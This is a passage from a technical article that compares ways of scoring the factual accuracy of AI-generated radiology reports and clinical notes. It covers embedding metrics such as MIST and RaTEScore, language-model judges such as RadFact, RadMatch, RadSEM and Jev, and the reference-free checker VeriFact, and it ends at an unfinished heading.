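MIST did best on the radiology summaries, where it tied for the highest correlation with factual F1 and had the highest correlation with factual recall, at 0.73. On the long notes, it did much worse than ROUGE-1 recall. With 54 notes, the rough 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.05 to 0.53 for MIST and 0.66 to 0.87 for ROUGE, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

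Ben Abacha and colleagues offer a partial explanation for ROUGE's strong results on their in-house visit notes, which include the 54 long ones. Some of the reference notes began as drafts from summarisation models. A note generated by similar software is therefore likely to share the reference's wording, which gives word overlap an advantage it might not have against notes physicians wrote from scratch.

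This helps explain why ROUGE did so well, but not why MIST did so badly, since notes that share wording also share concepts. Note length may be part of the reason for MIST's poor result. If a reference contains dozens of concepts, almost any concept in the candidate will have a fairly close neighbour there, so the cosines do little to distinguish correct facts from incorrect ones.

On the four sets of note sections, MIST had the weakest correlation of all 21 scores with both hallucinations and omissions. Its best correlation was -0.16, for omissions in the assessment section, where ROUGE-1 precision reached -0.30.

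Annotators' hallucination counts for the same radiology summaries had a correlation of only 0.34, so no score could be expected to track those counts closely. On the long notes, their counts had a correlation of 0.97, though this comes from only 20 pairs of conversation and note section. Poor annotation therefore probably doesn't explain MIST's correlation of 0.08 on those notes, where ROUGE-1 precision reached -0.73.

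### How much do the ensembles owe to MIST?

Averaged over the datasets, both ensembles correlated with factual F1 at 0.66, compared with 0.65 for BERTScore recall alone, 0.63 for ROUGE-1 recall and 0.47 for MIST. For the study's aggregate measure, which combines F1, hallucinations and omissions, MIST-Comb2 and BERTScore recall tied for the highest correlation, at 0.49.

The graph embeddings therefore added very little on average. They may have helped with the radiology summaries, where MIST-Comb1 beat BERTScore recall by 0.08, but they probably hurt on the long notes, where both ensembles did worse than ROUGE-1 recall. None of the 21 published scores combines ROUGE and BERTScore without MIST, so the embeddings' exact contribution is unknown.

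Even the small advantage may be overstated. Ben Abacha and colleagues tried more than 50 scores and variants and chose the 21 partly by their correlations on MTS-Dialog and the in-house notes, and the results include these same datasets. A new dataset would be a fairer test of the chosen ensembles.

Another of their metrics, MedBARTScore, worked better for hallucinations without using graph vectors. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other, and gives double weight to words with a medical meaning. Its correlation with the hallucination rate on MTS-Dialog was -0.46.

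### BioLORD: learn from names and definitions

RaTEScore gets its vectors from BioLORD, a language model that embeds medical text. BioLORD can therefore produce a vector for a phrase that no vocabulary contains, whereas a graph embedding has vectors only for concepts in the graph.

*BioLORD-2023* (Remy, Demuynck and Demeester, 2023) trains its model on batches of concept names and definitions. Training pulls each name towards its own definition and pushes it away from the others in the batch. For example, "ranitidine" moves closer to a description of a drug for stomach ulcers and away from a description of aspirin. Two names for the same disease share a definition, so they should end up close together even if they have no words in common.

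Only about 5% of UMLS concepts have a definition written by a person. To fill the gap, Remy and colleagues turn links in the UMLS into short descriptions, so they still use the graph, but as text. They also add 400,000 definitions that GPT-3.5 wrote with information from SNOMED CT. Reviewers with biomedical expertise judged more than 80% of a sample of these definitions good enough for patient education and more than 96% useful for machine learning. Some errors in the definitions will still have ended up in the vectors.

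This kind of training can also distort the model. An earlier BioLORD got better at medical concepts but slightly worse at judging how similar ordinary sentences are. Its correlation with human ratings on that task fell from 0.880 to 0.865. Remy and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the push-and-pull training, which exaggerates a few aspects of meaning, and they added later stages to counteract it. RaTEScore uses BioLORD-2023-C, a version without those stages.

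Schulz and Juric (2020), in *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?*, concluded that the embeddings available at the time could not represent medical terms adequately. To test them, they built collections of up to 726,158 pairs of terms from SNOMED CT. The hard pairs include synonyms with quite different spellings, such as "malaria" and "paludism", and terms with similar spellings but different meanings. Three doctors checked 1,200 pairs and largely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha 0.85). The tests predate BioLORD, so they don't show how well it would do, but they are a good reason to test it on hard cases.

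### How RaTEScore works

*RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is designed for radiology reports on any part of the body. A trained model first finds the entities in the two reports being compared and labels each as anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality or non-disease. The "non-" types mark findings that the report rules out, so "pleural effusion" in "no evidence of pleural effusion" is a non-abnormality.

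The program then does the following:

1. It embeds each entity's text with BioLORD.
2. For each candidate entity, it finds the reference entity with the highest cosine.
3. If the two types differ, it multiplies the cosine by a penalty factor, *p*.
4. It takes a weighted average of the results. The weights depend on the two types, because a mistake about an abnormality usually matters more than one about a normal finding.
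5. It repeats the process from the reference to the candidate and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

In symbols:

A = sum of (weight × similarity) / sum of weights, over the candidate entities

B = the same, over the reference entities

RaTEScore = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

A search program chose *p* and the weights to fit a set of radiologists' ratings.

Suppose the reference is "Pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." This example assumes equal weights, a *p* of 0.40 and a cosine of 0.90 between "pleural fluid" and "pleural effusion", all chosen only for illustration.

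| Candidate | Similarities | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural fluid. No pneumothorax. | 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. | 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.70 |

The correct rewording scores higher than the false report of a collapsed lung. If "pleural effusion" and "pleural fluid" each count as one entity, exact matching would give both candidates an entity F1 of 0.50.

RaTEScore also avoids the problem with MIST's printed formula. In the pneumonia example, with equal weights and matching types, A would be 0.90 and B would be 0.55, so the score would be 0.68 instead of 1.35.

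The penalty applies only to differences in *type*, though. "Left lung" and "right lung" are both anatomy, so if their vectors have a cosine of 0.90, confusing them lowers the score no more than writing "fluid" for "effusion". The program also chooses the closest entity by name before comparing types. If the reference reports an effusion on one side and rules it out on the other, a candidate's "effusion" matches both equally well. The formula doesn't specify which match to use, and only one of them triggers the penalty.

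### The tests of RaTEScore

On the 200 report pairs in ReXVal, Kendall's tau with the radiologists' error counts was 0.527 for RaTEScore, 0.515 for RadGraph F1, 0.511 for BERTScore and 0.462 for BLEU. Zhao and colleagues give these values without the minus sign. A lead of 0.012 on 200 pairs is too small to establish that RaTEScore is better than RadGraph F1.

Zhao and colleagues also built a larger test from reports covering 9 kinds of imaging and 22 body regions. Radiologists rated each of 1,856 pairs of whole reports from 0 to 5. The last column below shows how often a rewrite that kept a report's meaning scored higher than one that reversed it. It comes from a separate test, in which a language model rewrote 847 reports both ways.

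| Score | Kendall's tau with ratings | Faithful version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.462 | 67.0% |
| SPICE, a score for image captions | 0.453 | 14.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.439 | 46.3% |
| BERTScore | 0.413 | 14.0% |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.294 | 66.6% |

BERTScore's 14% shows that general embeddings, like word counts, can score an opposite statement in similar words above a faithful rewording. RaTEScore did far better, but in a third of cases it did not score the faithful version higher. CheXbert similarity did almost as well as RaTEScore using only labels for chest conditions.

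Some features of the larger test favour RaTEScore. The candidates were real reports, often about other patients, rather than generated ones. They were chosen as the most similar to the reference according to BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, CIDEr (another word-overlap score) and RaTEScore itself. RadGraph F1 was not used in the selection. Zhao and colleagues also fitted RaTEScore's weights to ratings from the same collection, although they held back a fifth of it for testing.

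The choice of embedding matters. On single sentences, RaTEScore's Pearson correlation with the radiologists was 0.540 using BioLORD, 0.519 using RadBERT and 0.368 using CXR-BERT, although the other two were trained on radiology text. This supports BioLORD's approach of learning from definitions. But Zhao and colleagues chose BioLORD because it did best in this comparison, so the 0.540 may be slightly too high.

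Entity extraction is a weak point, as the chosen extractor had an F1 of only 0.571 on its own test set. If it assigns the wrong type to a ruled-out finding, the score includes an undeserved penalty.

The approach has since spread beyond radiology. *HARE* uses the same combination of entity recognition and embedding similarity for pathology reports.

### Rare concepts, missing links and old vocabularies

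A graph embedding can perform well on average and still have poor vectors for rare concepts. The SNOMED CT graph that Chang and colleagues used has nearly 294,000 concepts and about 2.07 million facts, with links recorded in both directions. That is roughly seven distinct links per concept, and many rare diseases presumably have fewer. If a disease's only link is "is a lung disease", TransE has no information to separate it from any other disease with only that link.

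Standard tests don't show well how embeddings handle new or rare concepts. Chang and colleagues moved triples out of the test set if they contained a concept absent from the training set, so the results don't cover new concepts. They also grouped their results by type of relation, not by how rare a concept was.

A common test is *link prediction*, in which the program hides one end of a true triple and the model ranks every concept in the graph as a possible answer. ComplEx, the best of the five models, ranked the right concept first in 36% of cases and in the top ten in 65%, compared with 21% and 60% for TransE. These results are impressive given almost 294,000 candidates, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a particular medical statement is true.

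Earlier results on similarity can look better than they are. *Snomed2Vec* (Agarwal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) reported a five- to sixfold improvement in "concept similarity" over embeddings trained on other data. According to Schulz and Juric, the pairs in that test came from SNOMED CT's own relations. This gives a model trained on SNOMED CT an advantage, so a high score doesn't show that its cosine similarities match a doctor's judgment.

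Missing links can also teach a model something false. A random replacement may produce a true statement that is missing from the graph, and training then pushes the two concepts apart. The adversarial method could make this worse, because it looks for plausible "false" triples. TransE also doesn't allow for degrees of certainty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Method to Learn Embedding of a Probabilistic Medical Knowledge Graph* that medical relations are often probabilistic. For example, pneumonia usually, but not always, causes a fever.

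The vectors also depend on the vocabulary version. Chang and colleagues used the second UMLS release of 2019, which predates Covid-19, so their embedding has no vector for the disease. The first BioLORD used a release from late 2020, and Remy and colleagues later moved to one from 2023, partly to include knowledge about Covid-19. Unlike Chang and colleagues' embedding, BioLORD can produce a vector for a name missing from its UMLS release, though the vector may be poor.

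Existing concepts change too: SNOMED CT retires those that are ambiguous, outdated or duplicated and points users to replacements. Schulz and Juric extracted about 42,000 pairs from the January 2019 release, each linking a retired concept to a possible replacement. If the entity linker and the embedding use different releases, the linker may output an identifier for which the embedding has no vector. Ben Abacha and colleagues don't name the UMLS release used for MIST, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

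These problems also matter outside scoring, because graph embeddings are still used. *Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence vs Native Large Language Model Performance* (2025) describes a system for US medical licensing questions that uses TransE and RotatE vectors for SNOMED CT and RxNorm, a drug vocabulary.

Newer releases and denser graphs could reduce many of these errors, but they wouldn't add any information about the patient. The vector for "stroke" is the same whether the patient had one yesterday, in 2009 or never. Like MEDCON, MIST would give the two invented notes in the previous section a perfect score of 1, despite the candidate's four errors. RaTEScore's types could reveal the chest pain error, but its formula doesn't treat doses, dates or relatives specially.

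## What changes when a language model extracts and compares the facts?

A language model can compare whole statements, so it needs no separate rule for doses, dates or relatives. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model splits the candidate and the reference into atomic claims.
2. A second model, or the same one again, acts as the *judge*. It decides whether the reference supports each candidate claim, and whether the candidate supports each reference claim.
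3. A program computes precision (the share of candidate claims with support), recall (the share of reference claims with support) and F1.

The table applies this to three invented candidates from earlier sections, assuming the models make no mistakes. The visit note with four errors splits into five claims, and only the claim that the patient takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation is right.

| Candidate | Earlier score | F1 from claims |
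|---|---|---|
| Visit note with four errors | MEDCON 1.00 | 0.20 |
| X-ray report with the effusion on the wrong side | RadGraph F1 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Correct X-ray report in other words | RadGraph F1 0.27 | 1.00 |

The correct rewording now beats the wrong report. In practice, though, models do make mistakes, both in splitting and in judging.

### RadFact and DocLens

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RadFact alongside a generator of chest X-ray reports. RadFact uses Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, as its judge, with ten worked examples in the prompt. On a standard test set, the generator matched or beat earlier ones on every score compared. Yet by RadFact's count, the reference reports supported only 52.9% of the generator's sentences. The rest are not all false, because a radiologist may leave out something visible on the image.

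RadFact's judge answers only yes or no. An invented tumour, a wrong side and a harmless extra detail therefore all cost the same.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, applied the procedure to visit notes, summaries of radiology reports and summaries of patients' questions. GPT-4 split the texts, and three different models served as judges. One example from the paper compares two notes with three claims from a physical examination:

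| Reference claim | Note in prose | Note as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs clear on both sides, with no wheezes, rales or rhonchi (abnormal breath sounds) | Says only that the lungs are clear | Gives the whole claim |
| Grade 2/6 heart murmur, unchanged | Gives the whole claim | Leaves out "unchanged" |
| No masses or tenderness in the abdomen | Leaves out masses | Leaves out masses |

A medical expert knows that clear lungs have no wheezes, so the human verdict was two supported claims for the prose note and one for the list. GPT-4 gave the same counts. Mistral, a smaller open model, counted one for the prose note and all three for the list, which reversed the ranking. It treated partial support as full support and missed the inference about the lungs. The two models rated the same note higher in only about 78% of the study's note pairs.

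Medical experts then compared pairs of notes on which GPT-4's claim recall and MEDCON recall disagreed. The experts' completeness scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 to 0.82 with claim recall, depending on the section of the note, and 0.13 to 0.14 with MEDCON recall. This comparison favours claim recall, because the experts estimated what share of GPT-4's own claims each note supported. It therefore tests how well GPT-4 judges whether a note supports a claim, but not how well it splits text into claims. However, GPT-4's claim recall also did better when the experts simply chose the more complete note.

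### Listing errors, or filling in a form

GREEN (Generative Radiology Report Evaluation and Error Notation) does not use stored claims. One model reads both reports, then lists and describes the clinically significant errors in six categories, such as missed findings and wrong locations. It also produces a single score.

The descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. *RadMatch* points out that GREEN doesn't link its errors to particular sentences, so a reader can't tell whether the model considered every finding. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the judge and the prompt determine what counts as one finding or as a partial match. CRIMSON, a later method that weights errors by severity, lists the abnormal findings it matched, but it also does everything in a single call to the model.

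The model can also fill in a fixed form. *SPEC-CXR*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, gives the model both reports and a list of 89 findings and 33 diagnoses. For each item that either report mentions, the model records whether the reports agree on its presence, location, severity and change over time. The score is the number of disagreements. In their example, the reference describes a stable right pneumothorax, a normal heart and a rib fracture. The candidate describes a left pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and no fracture. That makes four errors: the wrong side, the missing word "stable", the false heart finding and the missed fracture.

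In a manual check of 50 report pairs, the form was right about presence in 91.8% of cases but about change over time in only 75.3%. If a report began by mentioning an earlier X-ray, the model tended to treat every later sentence as a comparison. The list also has gaps. It covered everything in 81.9% of reports by a language model's count, compared with 56.8% for the 14 CheXbert categories.

### RadMatch on one pair of reports

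RadMatch stores a record of every finding and computes its score from that record. Its paper follows this pair, from a scan to rule out pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries):

- **Reference:** no pulmonary embolism; moderate pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs); moderate effusions on both sides; mildly enlarged heart; stable spondylosis (wear of the spine).
- **Candidate:** mildly enlarged heart; pneumonia in the right middle lobe; no pulmonary edema; small right and moderate left effusion; worsening spondylosis.

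A language model reads each report separately and extracts its findings. It records whether each finding is normal or abnormal, which side it is on, any measurements and any change over time. It also rates each finding's urgency as critical, urgent, notable or routine, taking into account the reason for the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor ordered the scan to check for one, but could be routine in a report on another problem.

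**Match.** A second call groups findings that concern the same organ and the same abnormality. A group can contain several findings from each report, so the reference's single finding of effusions on both sides is grouped with the candidate's two separate effusions. This removes much of the effect of splitting one report more finely than the other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" are also grouped, since both concern pulmonary edema. The embolism statement and the pneumonia remain unmatched. A program checks that every finding is either in a group or on the unmatched list, and repeats the call up to twice if any are missing.

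**Grade.** Within each group, rules and a language model compare ten attributes:

| Compared by | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Rules | Presence, side |
| Language model | Location, extent, severity, appearance, diagnosis, certainty |
| Both | Change over time, measurements |

A difference is *major* if it would change the patient's care and *minor* if the candidate is partly right. For example, a rule flags two sizes if they differ by more than 20% and by at least 2 mm. The language model then grades the difference as major if the sizes fall on opposite sides of a threshold that doctors use for decisions, such as 6 mm for a lung nodule.

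Major differences count as errors, as do most omissions and every abnormal finding that the reference doesn't support. RadMatch excuses a missing normal statement if it is routine, because hospitals differ in how many of these they include. Each error takes the highest urgency among the findings involved. The main score is then:

significant errors = errors rated critical, urgent or notable

This candidate has three: the missing embolism statement, the reversed edema and the unsupported pneumonia. The smaller right effusion is not a major difference. The change in the spondylosis from "stable" to "worsening" is major, but the finding is routine, so it adds only to the count of *all* errors, which becomes four.

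### What radiologists changed

Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies (48 CT scans and 12 chest X-rays), with one radiologist per study. They confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors of some kind.

The radiologists disagreed much more about significance. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch graded as significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also found 13 significant errors that RadMatch had missed or graded too low. They kept the lowest share for abdominal CT, at 43 of 61. Even so, in 53 of the 60 studies, the corrected number of significant errors was within one of RadMatch's.

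The radiologists could see each decision before they judged it, and people tend to accept a plausible answer already on the screen. The figures therefore show how many decisions the radiologists accepted on review, which is an easier test than agreement with radiologists who start from the two reports alone. Not all of the 25 decisions they rejected are clear mistakes, because radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant.

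### A statement and its opposite

Soft matching often treats "effusion" and "no effusion" as similar. RadSEM addresses this by not allowing two statements to match if they could not both be true of the same patient at the same time. A language model rewrites the findings as single-fact sentences and applies this rule, and ordinary code then computes the score.

Pairs that pass the rule can still lose credit:

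credit = (1/3)^k × detail factor

Here *k* counts the ways one statement is only part of the other, such as "left upper lobe" and "left lung". The detail factor is 1 if details such as size agree, 0.75 if they partly agree and 0.5 if they don't. If the reference has an 8 mm nodule in the left upper lobe and the candidate has only a left lung nodule, the credit is 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17.

RadSEM then computes one F1 for abnormal statements and another for normal ones, where each unmatched sentence counts as an error:

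F1 = 2 × credit / (2 × credit + unmatched sentences)

If both kinds are present, the final score is 0.9 times the abnormal F1 plus 0.1 times the normal F1.

With these weights, falsely denying a finding lowers the score only slightly more than leaving it out, although the denial could mislead a doctor more. Suppose the reference has a left pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and a normal mediastinum (the middle of the chest). One candidate gets the last two right and leaves out the effusion. Its abnormal F1 is 2/3 and its normal F1 is 1, so it scores 0.70. Another candidate adds that there is no left effusion. This false denial counts as a normal statement, so it lowers only the normal F1, to 2/3, and the score is 0.67.

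Yang and colleagues tested RadSEM on 599 reference texts, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. RadSEM scored the faithful rewrite higher 597 times. In another test, they damaged 2,448 reports in steps to make five levels of quality, and RadSEM put all five in the right order for 81.9% of the reports. These results are strong, but the rule was designed to catch reversed statements, and real generators make many subtler errors.

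The methods also differ in how often they count one reversal. If the reference reports an effusion and the candidate denies it:

| Method | What it records |
|---|---|
| RadFact | One unsupported claim in each direction, which lowers both precision and recall |
| RadSEM | Two unmatched sentences, one abnormal and one normal |
| RadMatch | One match with a major error in presence |
| Jev, in its one-question version | One contradicted candidate claim |

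### Jev: one question per claim

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* uses it as a cheap judge. A small local model first splits the reports into claims. Jev then gets one question per claim, which is whether the other report supports it. The possible answers are *supported*, *contradicted* and *not addressed*.

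The score is a sum, where lower is better:

discrepancy = sum over candidate claims of (P(contradicted) + P(not addressed)) + sum over reference claims of P(not addressed)

The formula ignores contradictions on the reference side, because the candidate side has already counted them. In the paper's example, the reference contains a left effusion and no pneumothorax. Jev gave these answers for three claims:

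| Candidate claim | Jev's answer | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion | Contradicted, 1.00 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | Supported, 1.00 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | Not addressed, 1.00 | 1 |

If the candidate made only these claims, it would address both reference findings. Those findings would add nothing to the discrepancy, which would be 2. Because the score is a sum, long reports tend to get higher values than short ones of the same quality.

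The researchers also tested how well Jev detects planted errors in single sentences. For sentences changed to deny a finding they had originally reported, the AUC was 0.977. With a cutoff of 0.5, Jev detected 91.9% of the 1,398 false denials. It was less reliable for changed device names, detecting 66.9%.

This test used a longer version with seven questions per claim, and the unaltered sentences appeared word for word in the report Jev checked them against, so it doesn't show how often the one-question version would reject a correct paraphrase. Jev also failed on a double negative in a separate set of invented sentences, labelling "no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicted by a report of a left effusion.

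Judging 100 report pairs with one question per claim costs 2.3 to 2.6 US cents, not including the splitting. This uses 43 to 45% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text that the company charges for) than the seven-question version, and it agreed with radiologists' error counts about equally well. In a small demonstration with the three claims above, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answers as Jev in all five runs, but cost nearly four times as much and took about three times as long.

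### The same note, split into different numbers of facts

*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) used four language models to split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. The last column below shows the share of sentences in notes on medical procedures that GPT-4o classified as fully covered by the list of facts.

| Model | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Facts per sentence, procedure notes | Sentences fully covered, procedure notes |
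|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1.55 | 1.45 | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.45 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.98 | 1.12 | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.89 | 49.4% |

For the same discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B. Some of this difference is style, but Llama 3 8B also left out a lot and sometimes repeated itself endlessly. Clinicians who reviewed 20 of the lists found only one that was complete. They judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, so its main problem was that it left facts out. Some lists for long notes had more than 200 facts and still had gaps. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may leave out less.

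Omissions during extraction are a serious problem because they can't be seen in the score. If the model skips a penicillin allergy when it splits the reference into facts, a generated text that leaves out the allergy can still get a recall of 1.

Splitting claims more finely can also change a score when nothing is missing. The three examination claims in the DocLens example contain eight separate facts. If a program counts those facts instead, and the judge treats clear lungs as having no abnormal sounds, the prose note's score rises from 0.67 to 7/8 (0.88) and the list's from 0.33 to 6/8 (0.75). If the judge requires a mention of each abnormal sound, the prose note scores only 4/8, below the list.

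As with the doctors who counted facts by hand, part of the effect cancels when the score is a ratio, but not when it is a sum such as Jev's. RadMatch's error count is also vulnerable, despite its many-to-many matching. Its developers had a language model look for the causes in 20 cases where the count differed most from the radiologists'. Eleven were overcounts, and in four of these RadMatch had split one clinical judgment into several findings.

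### The same reports, scored five times

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* scored the same 50 report pairs five times with each method. Rank agreement is the typical Kendall's tau between two runs.

| Method | Pairs with the same score in all five runs | Rank agreement |
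|---|---|---|
| GREEN, most likely word each time | 100% | 1.000 |
| RadFact, temperature 0 | 88% | 0.928 |
| RadMatch, temperature 0 | 82% | 0.965 |
| RadMatch, temperature 1 | 10% | 0.662 |
| Jev, one question | 0% | 0.990 |

At temperature 1, RadMatch's ranking of the reports changed substantially from run to run. Setting the temperature to 0 removed most of this variation and, in this test, also raised the average correlation with radiologists' error counts from 0.400 to 0.468. Jev's 0% matters little, because its scores are sums of probabilities that shift slightly each time, and the order of the reports hardly changed. However, Jev had an advantage because the researchers split the reports into claims once and reused them, so its result leaves out any variation in splitting.

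Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical results, because a graphics processor can produce tiny numerical differences when it handles many requests together. How often scores repeat also depends on the model and the reports. The table used a Qwen model to run RadMatch. With Google's Gemma 4 31B at temperature 0, *RadMatch* reports identical scores for 99.5% of pairs on two sets of chest X-ray reports, but for only 76% on longer CT reports.

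Switching the judge changes the average error count more. On the ReXVal reports, RadMatch found 1.40 errors per report with GPT-5.2 and 1.62 with GPT-4.1, although both versions agreed equally well with radiologists. If two developers score their report generators with different judges, a difference of 0.2 errors per report could therefore come entirely from the judges.

### One direct question does about as well

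The RadMatch paper also tests the simplest alternative, in which Gemma 4 31B receives both reports in a single call and is asked for the number of clinically significant errors. The table shows Kendall's tau with radiologists' error counts, signed so that higher is better.

| Reports and type of count | RadMatch | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert (chest X-rays), significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
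| RadPref (chest X-rays), all errors | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT (CT scans), significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Extracting, matching and grading did not improve agreement with radiologists overall. For all errors on CT, the single call was clearly better, even though it ran at temperature 1 and RadMatch ran at 0. RadMatch's high agreement is therefore mostly evidence that Gemma can compare two reports, not that the three stages help it do so.

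The Jev study supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave Jev whole sentences instead of atomic claims, agreement with radiologists fell by only about 0.015 on each of two datasets, which is within the margin of error.

The stages do seem to help separate serious errors from trivial ones, at least on CT. Radiologists found an average of 0.77 significant errors per CT report and 2.64 errors in total. RadMatch returned 1.15, while the single call returned 2.40, although its prompt asked only for significant errors. The single call's number also tracked the radiologists' insignificant errors (0.46) as closely as their significant ones (0.42). For RadMatch, the figures were 0.17 and 0.45. On RadEvalExpert, however, the single call's 3.43 was much closer than RadMatch's 2.18 to the 3.94 significant errors per report that radiologists found.

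### A count that people can inspect

The stronger argument for decomposition is that people can check the result. RadMatch's code computes its error count from the stored findings and grades, so a reader can trace every counted error to particular findings in the two reports. A score from a single model call can't be checked this way, and even if the model adds an explanation, the score may not follow from it.

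Across many reports, such records can reveal patterns that an average score does not show. Merlin, a model that writes reports on abdominal CT scans, reported a past hysterectomy in 84% of the studies in one test set, and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate. Another generator, CT-CHAT, reported collapsed lung tissue in 57% of the chest scans where the reference mentioned it and in 49% of those where the reference did not, so its statement is weak evidence of what the image shows.

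The records also let a doctor correct the score. For one chest CT scan, RadMatch counted four significant errors against the generator NV-Reason-CT. The generator wrote that there were no enlarged lymph nodes, although a 13 mm node was recorded in the reference report, and it added an enlarged heart, a widened pulmonary artery and a catheter running into the stomach. The patient had a breathing tube, so the catheter may well have been there even though the radiologist didn't mention it. A reviewer who sees the catheter on the scan can remove that error, leaving three.

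## Can a text be checked without a reference text?

Most of the scores described so far need a reference text. A hospital that uses software to draft its notes usually has none, because the software is there to save a physician from writing the note. The checker can instead compare the draft with the patient's own record, or with the conversation that the note describes, to see whether a statement fits this patient. It can also use a medical knowledge graph to see whether the statement fits general medical knowledge.

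### VeriFact: look up each claim in the record

A patient's record can contain far more text than a language model can reliably compare with a summary in one go. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, therefore search the record separately for each claim:

1. **Split.** A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the candidate text into atomic claims. It also splits every note in the record into facts.
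2. **Retrieve.** For each claim, a program searches these facts by embedding and by shared words, and another model reorders the results by relevance. The best versions kept 50 facts per claim.
3. **Judge.** Llama reads the claim and the retrieved facts, then chooses a verdict. "Supported" means that the facts fully support the claim, "not supported" covers contradictions and partial support, and "not addressed" means that the facts don't mention it.

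The output gives the share of claims with each verdict and a reason for every verdict.

In the paper's example, a generated summary describes a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. One of the other three was that doctors had put in a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. Another was that he had arrived with vomiting, which was not in the retrieved facts.

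The last one concerned a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact labelled it "not supported", but its explanation was that the facts didn't mention cardiomyopathy. Under the definitions above, the label should have been "not addressed". Confusion between these two labels was common.

### Is VeriFact better than a clinician?

Chung and colleagues tested the system on accounts of hospital stays for 100 patients in MIMIC-III. Each patient had two accounts, one by a physician and one that Llama wrote from the notes. The researchers split both into atomic claims and, separately, into whole sentences. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, and the majority label counted as correct. The labelling took 1,618 hours.

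These are the results for the accounts that Llama wrote:

| Unit | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact reached 93.2% agreement in the later version of the study, published in the journal NEJM AI, compared with 88.5% between clinicians.

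The table supports that conclusion less strongly than the headline figures appear to. In the 2025 version, the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims, so the comparison mixes two units. Also, one column measures agreement with a majority vote, while the other measures agreement with one colleague. Agreeing with the majority is easier because the vote removes many individual mistakes.

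Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and clinicians make mistakes independently and are each right 94% of the time. Two clinicians then agree on about 89% of claims, but one clinician agrees with the majority of three others on about 93%. By this rough estimate, VeriFact's 88.8% on atomic claims is somewhat worse than a typical clinician's score. For sentences, the same calculation gives a clinician about 90%, so VeriFact does better.

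Chung and colleagues also picked the best of several configurations using the same labels, which probably raised the figures slightly. The number of retrieved facts mattered most. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most their hardware allowed, so some wrong verdicts presumably come from passages the search missed.

Llama wrote, split and judged the summaries, and it may handle its own phrasing unusually well. A report on the published study in CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* notes that the study still used summaries from only one language model.

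### When the record is incomplete or wrong

VeriFact did much worse on the physicians' own accounts. It agreed with the majority about 79% of the time, even after the researchers merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one verdict. With all three verdicts kept separate, agreement was 10 to 15 percentage points lower. Clinicians also found these texts harder, and two of them agreed on only 73.3% of the atomic claims.

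Much of the difficulty comes from missing documents. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe an updated version of the dataset in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* and list what the database lacks, including notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient visits. The treating physicians had read such notes and spoken to the patients, but neither VeriFact nor the clinicians who labelled the statements had that information.

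The same problem can arise in a working hospital, although its records are more complete. If a physician corrects a generated draft after talking to the patient, the correction may be the only sentence that the record doesn't support. A new patient may have almost no record.

The record can also be wrong. VeriFact treats everything in it as true, so a mistaken diagnosis in an old note can support the same mistake in a new summary, even if a later note corrected it.

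The splitting step can introduce errors. One sentence in a generated summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. Llama turned part of this loosely worded sentence into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes.

VeriFact doesn't detect omissions because it checks only the statements in the candidate text. A discharge summary that consists of one true sentence would score 100%.

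### Ask two questions about every fact

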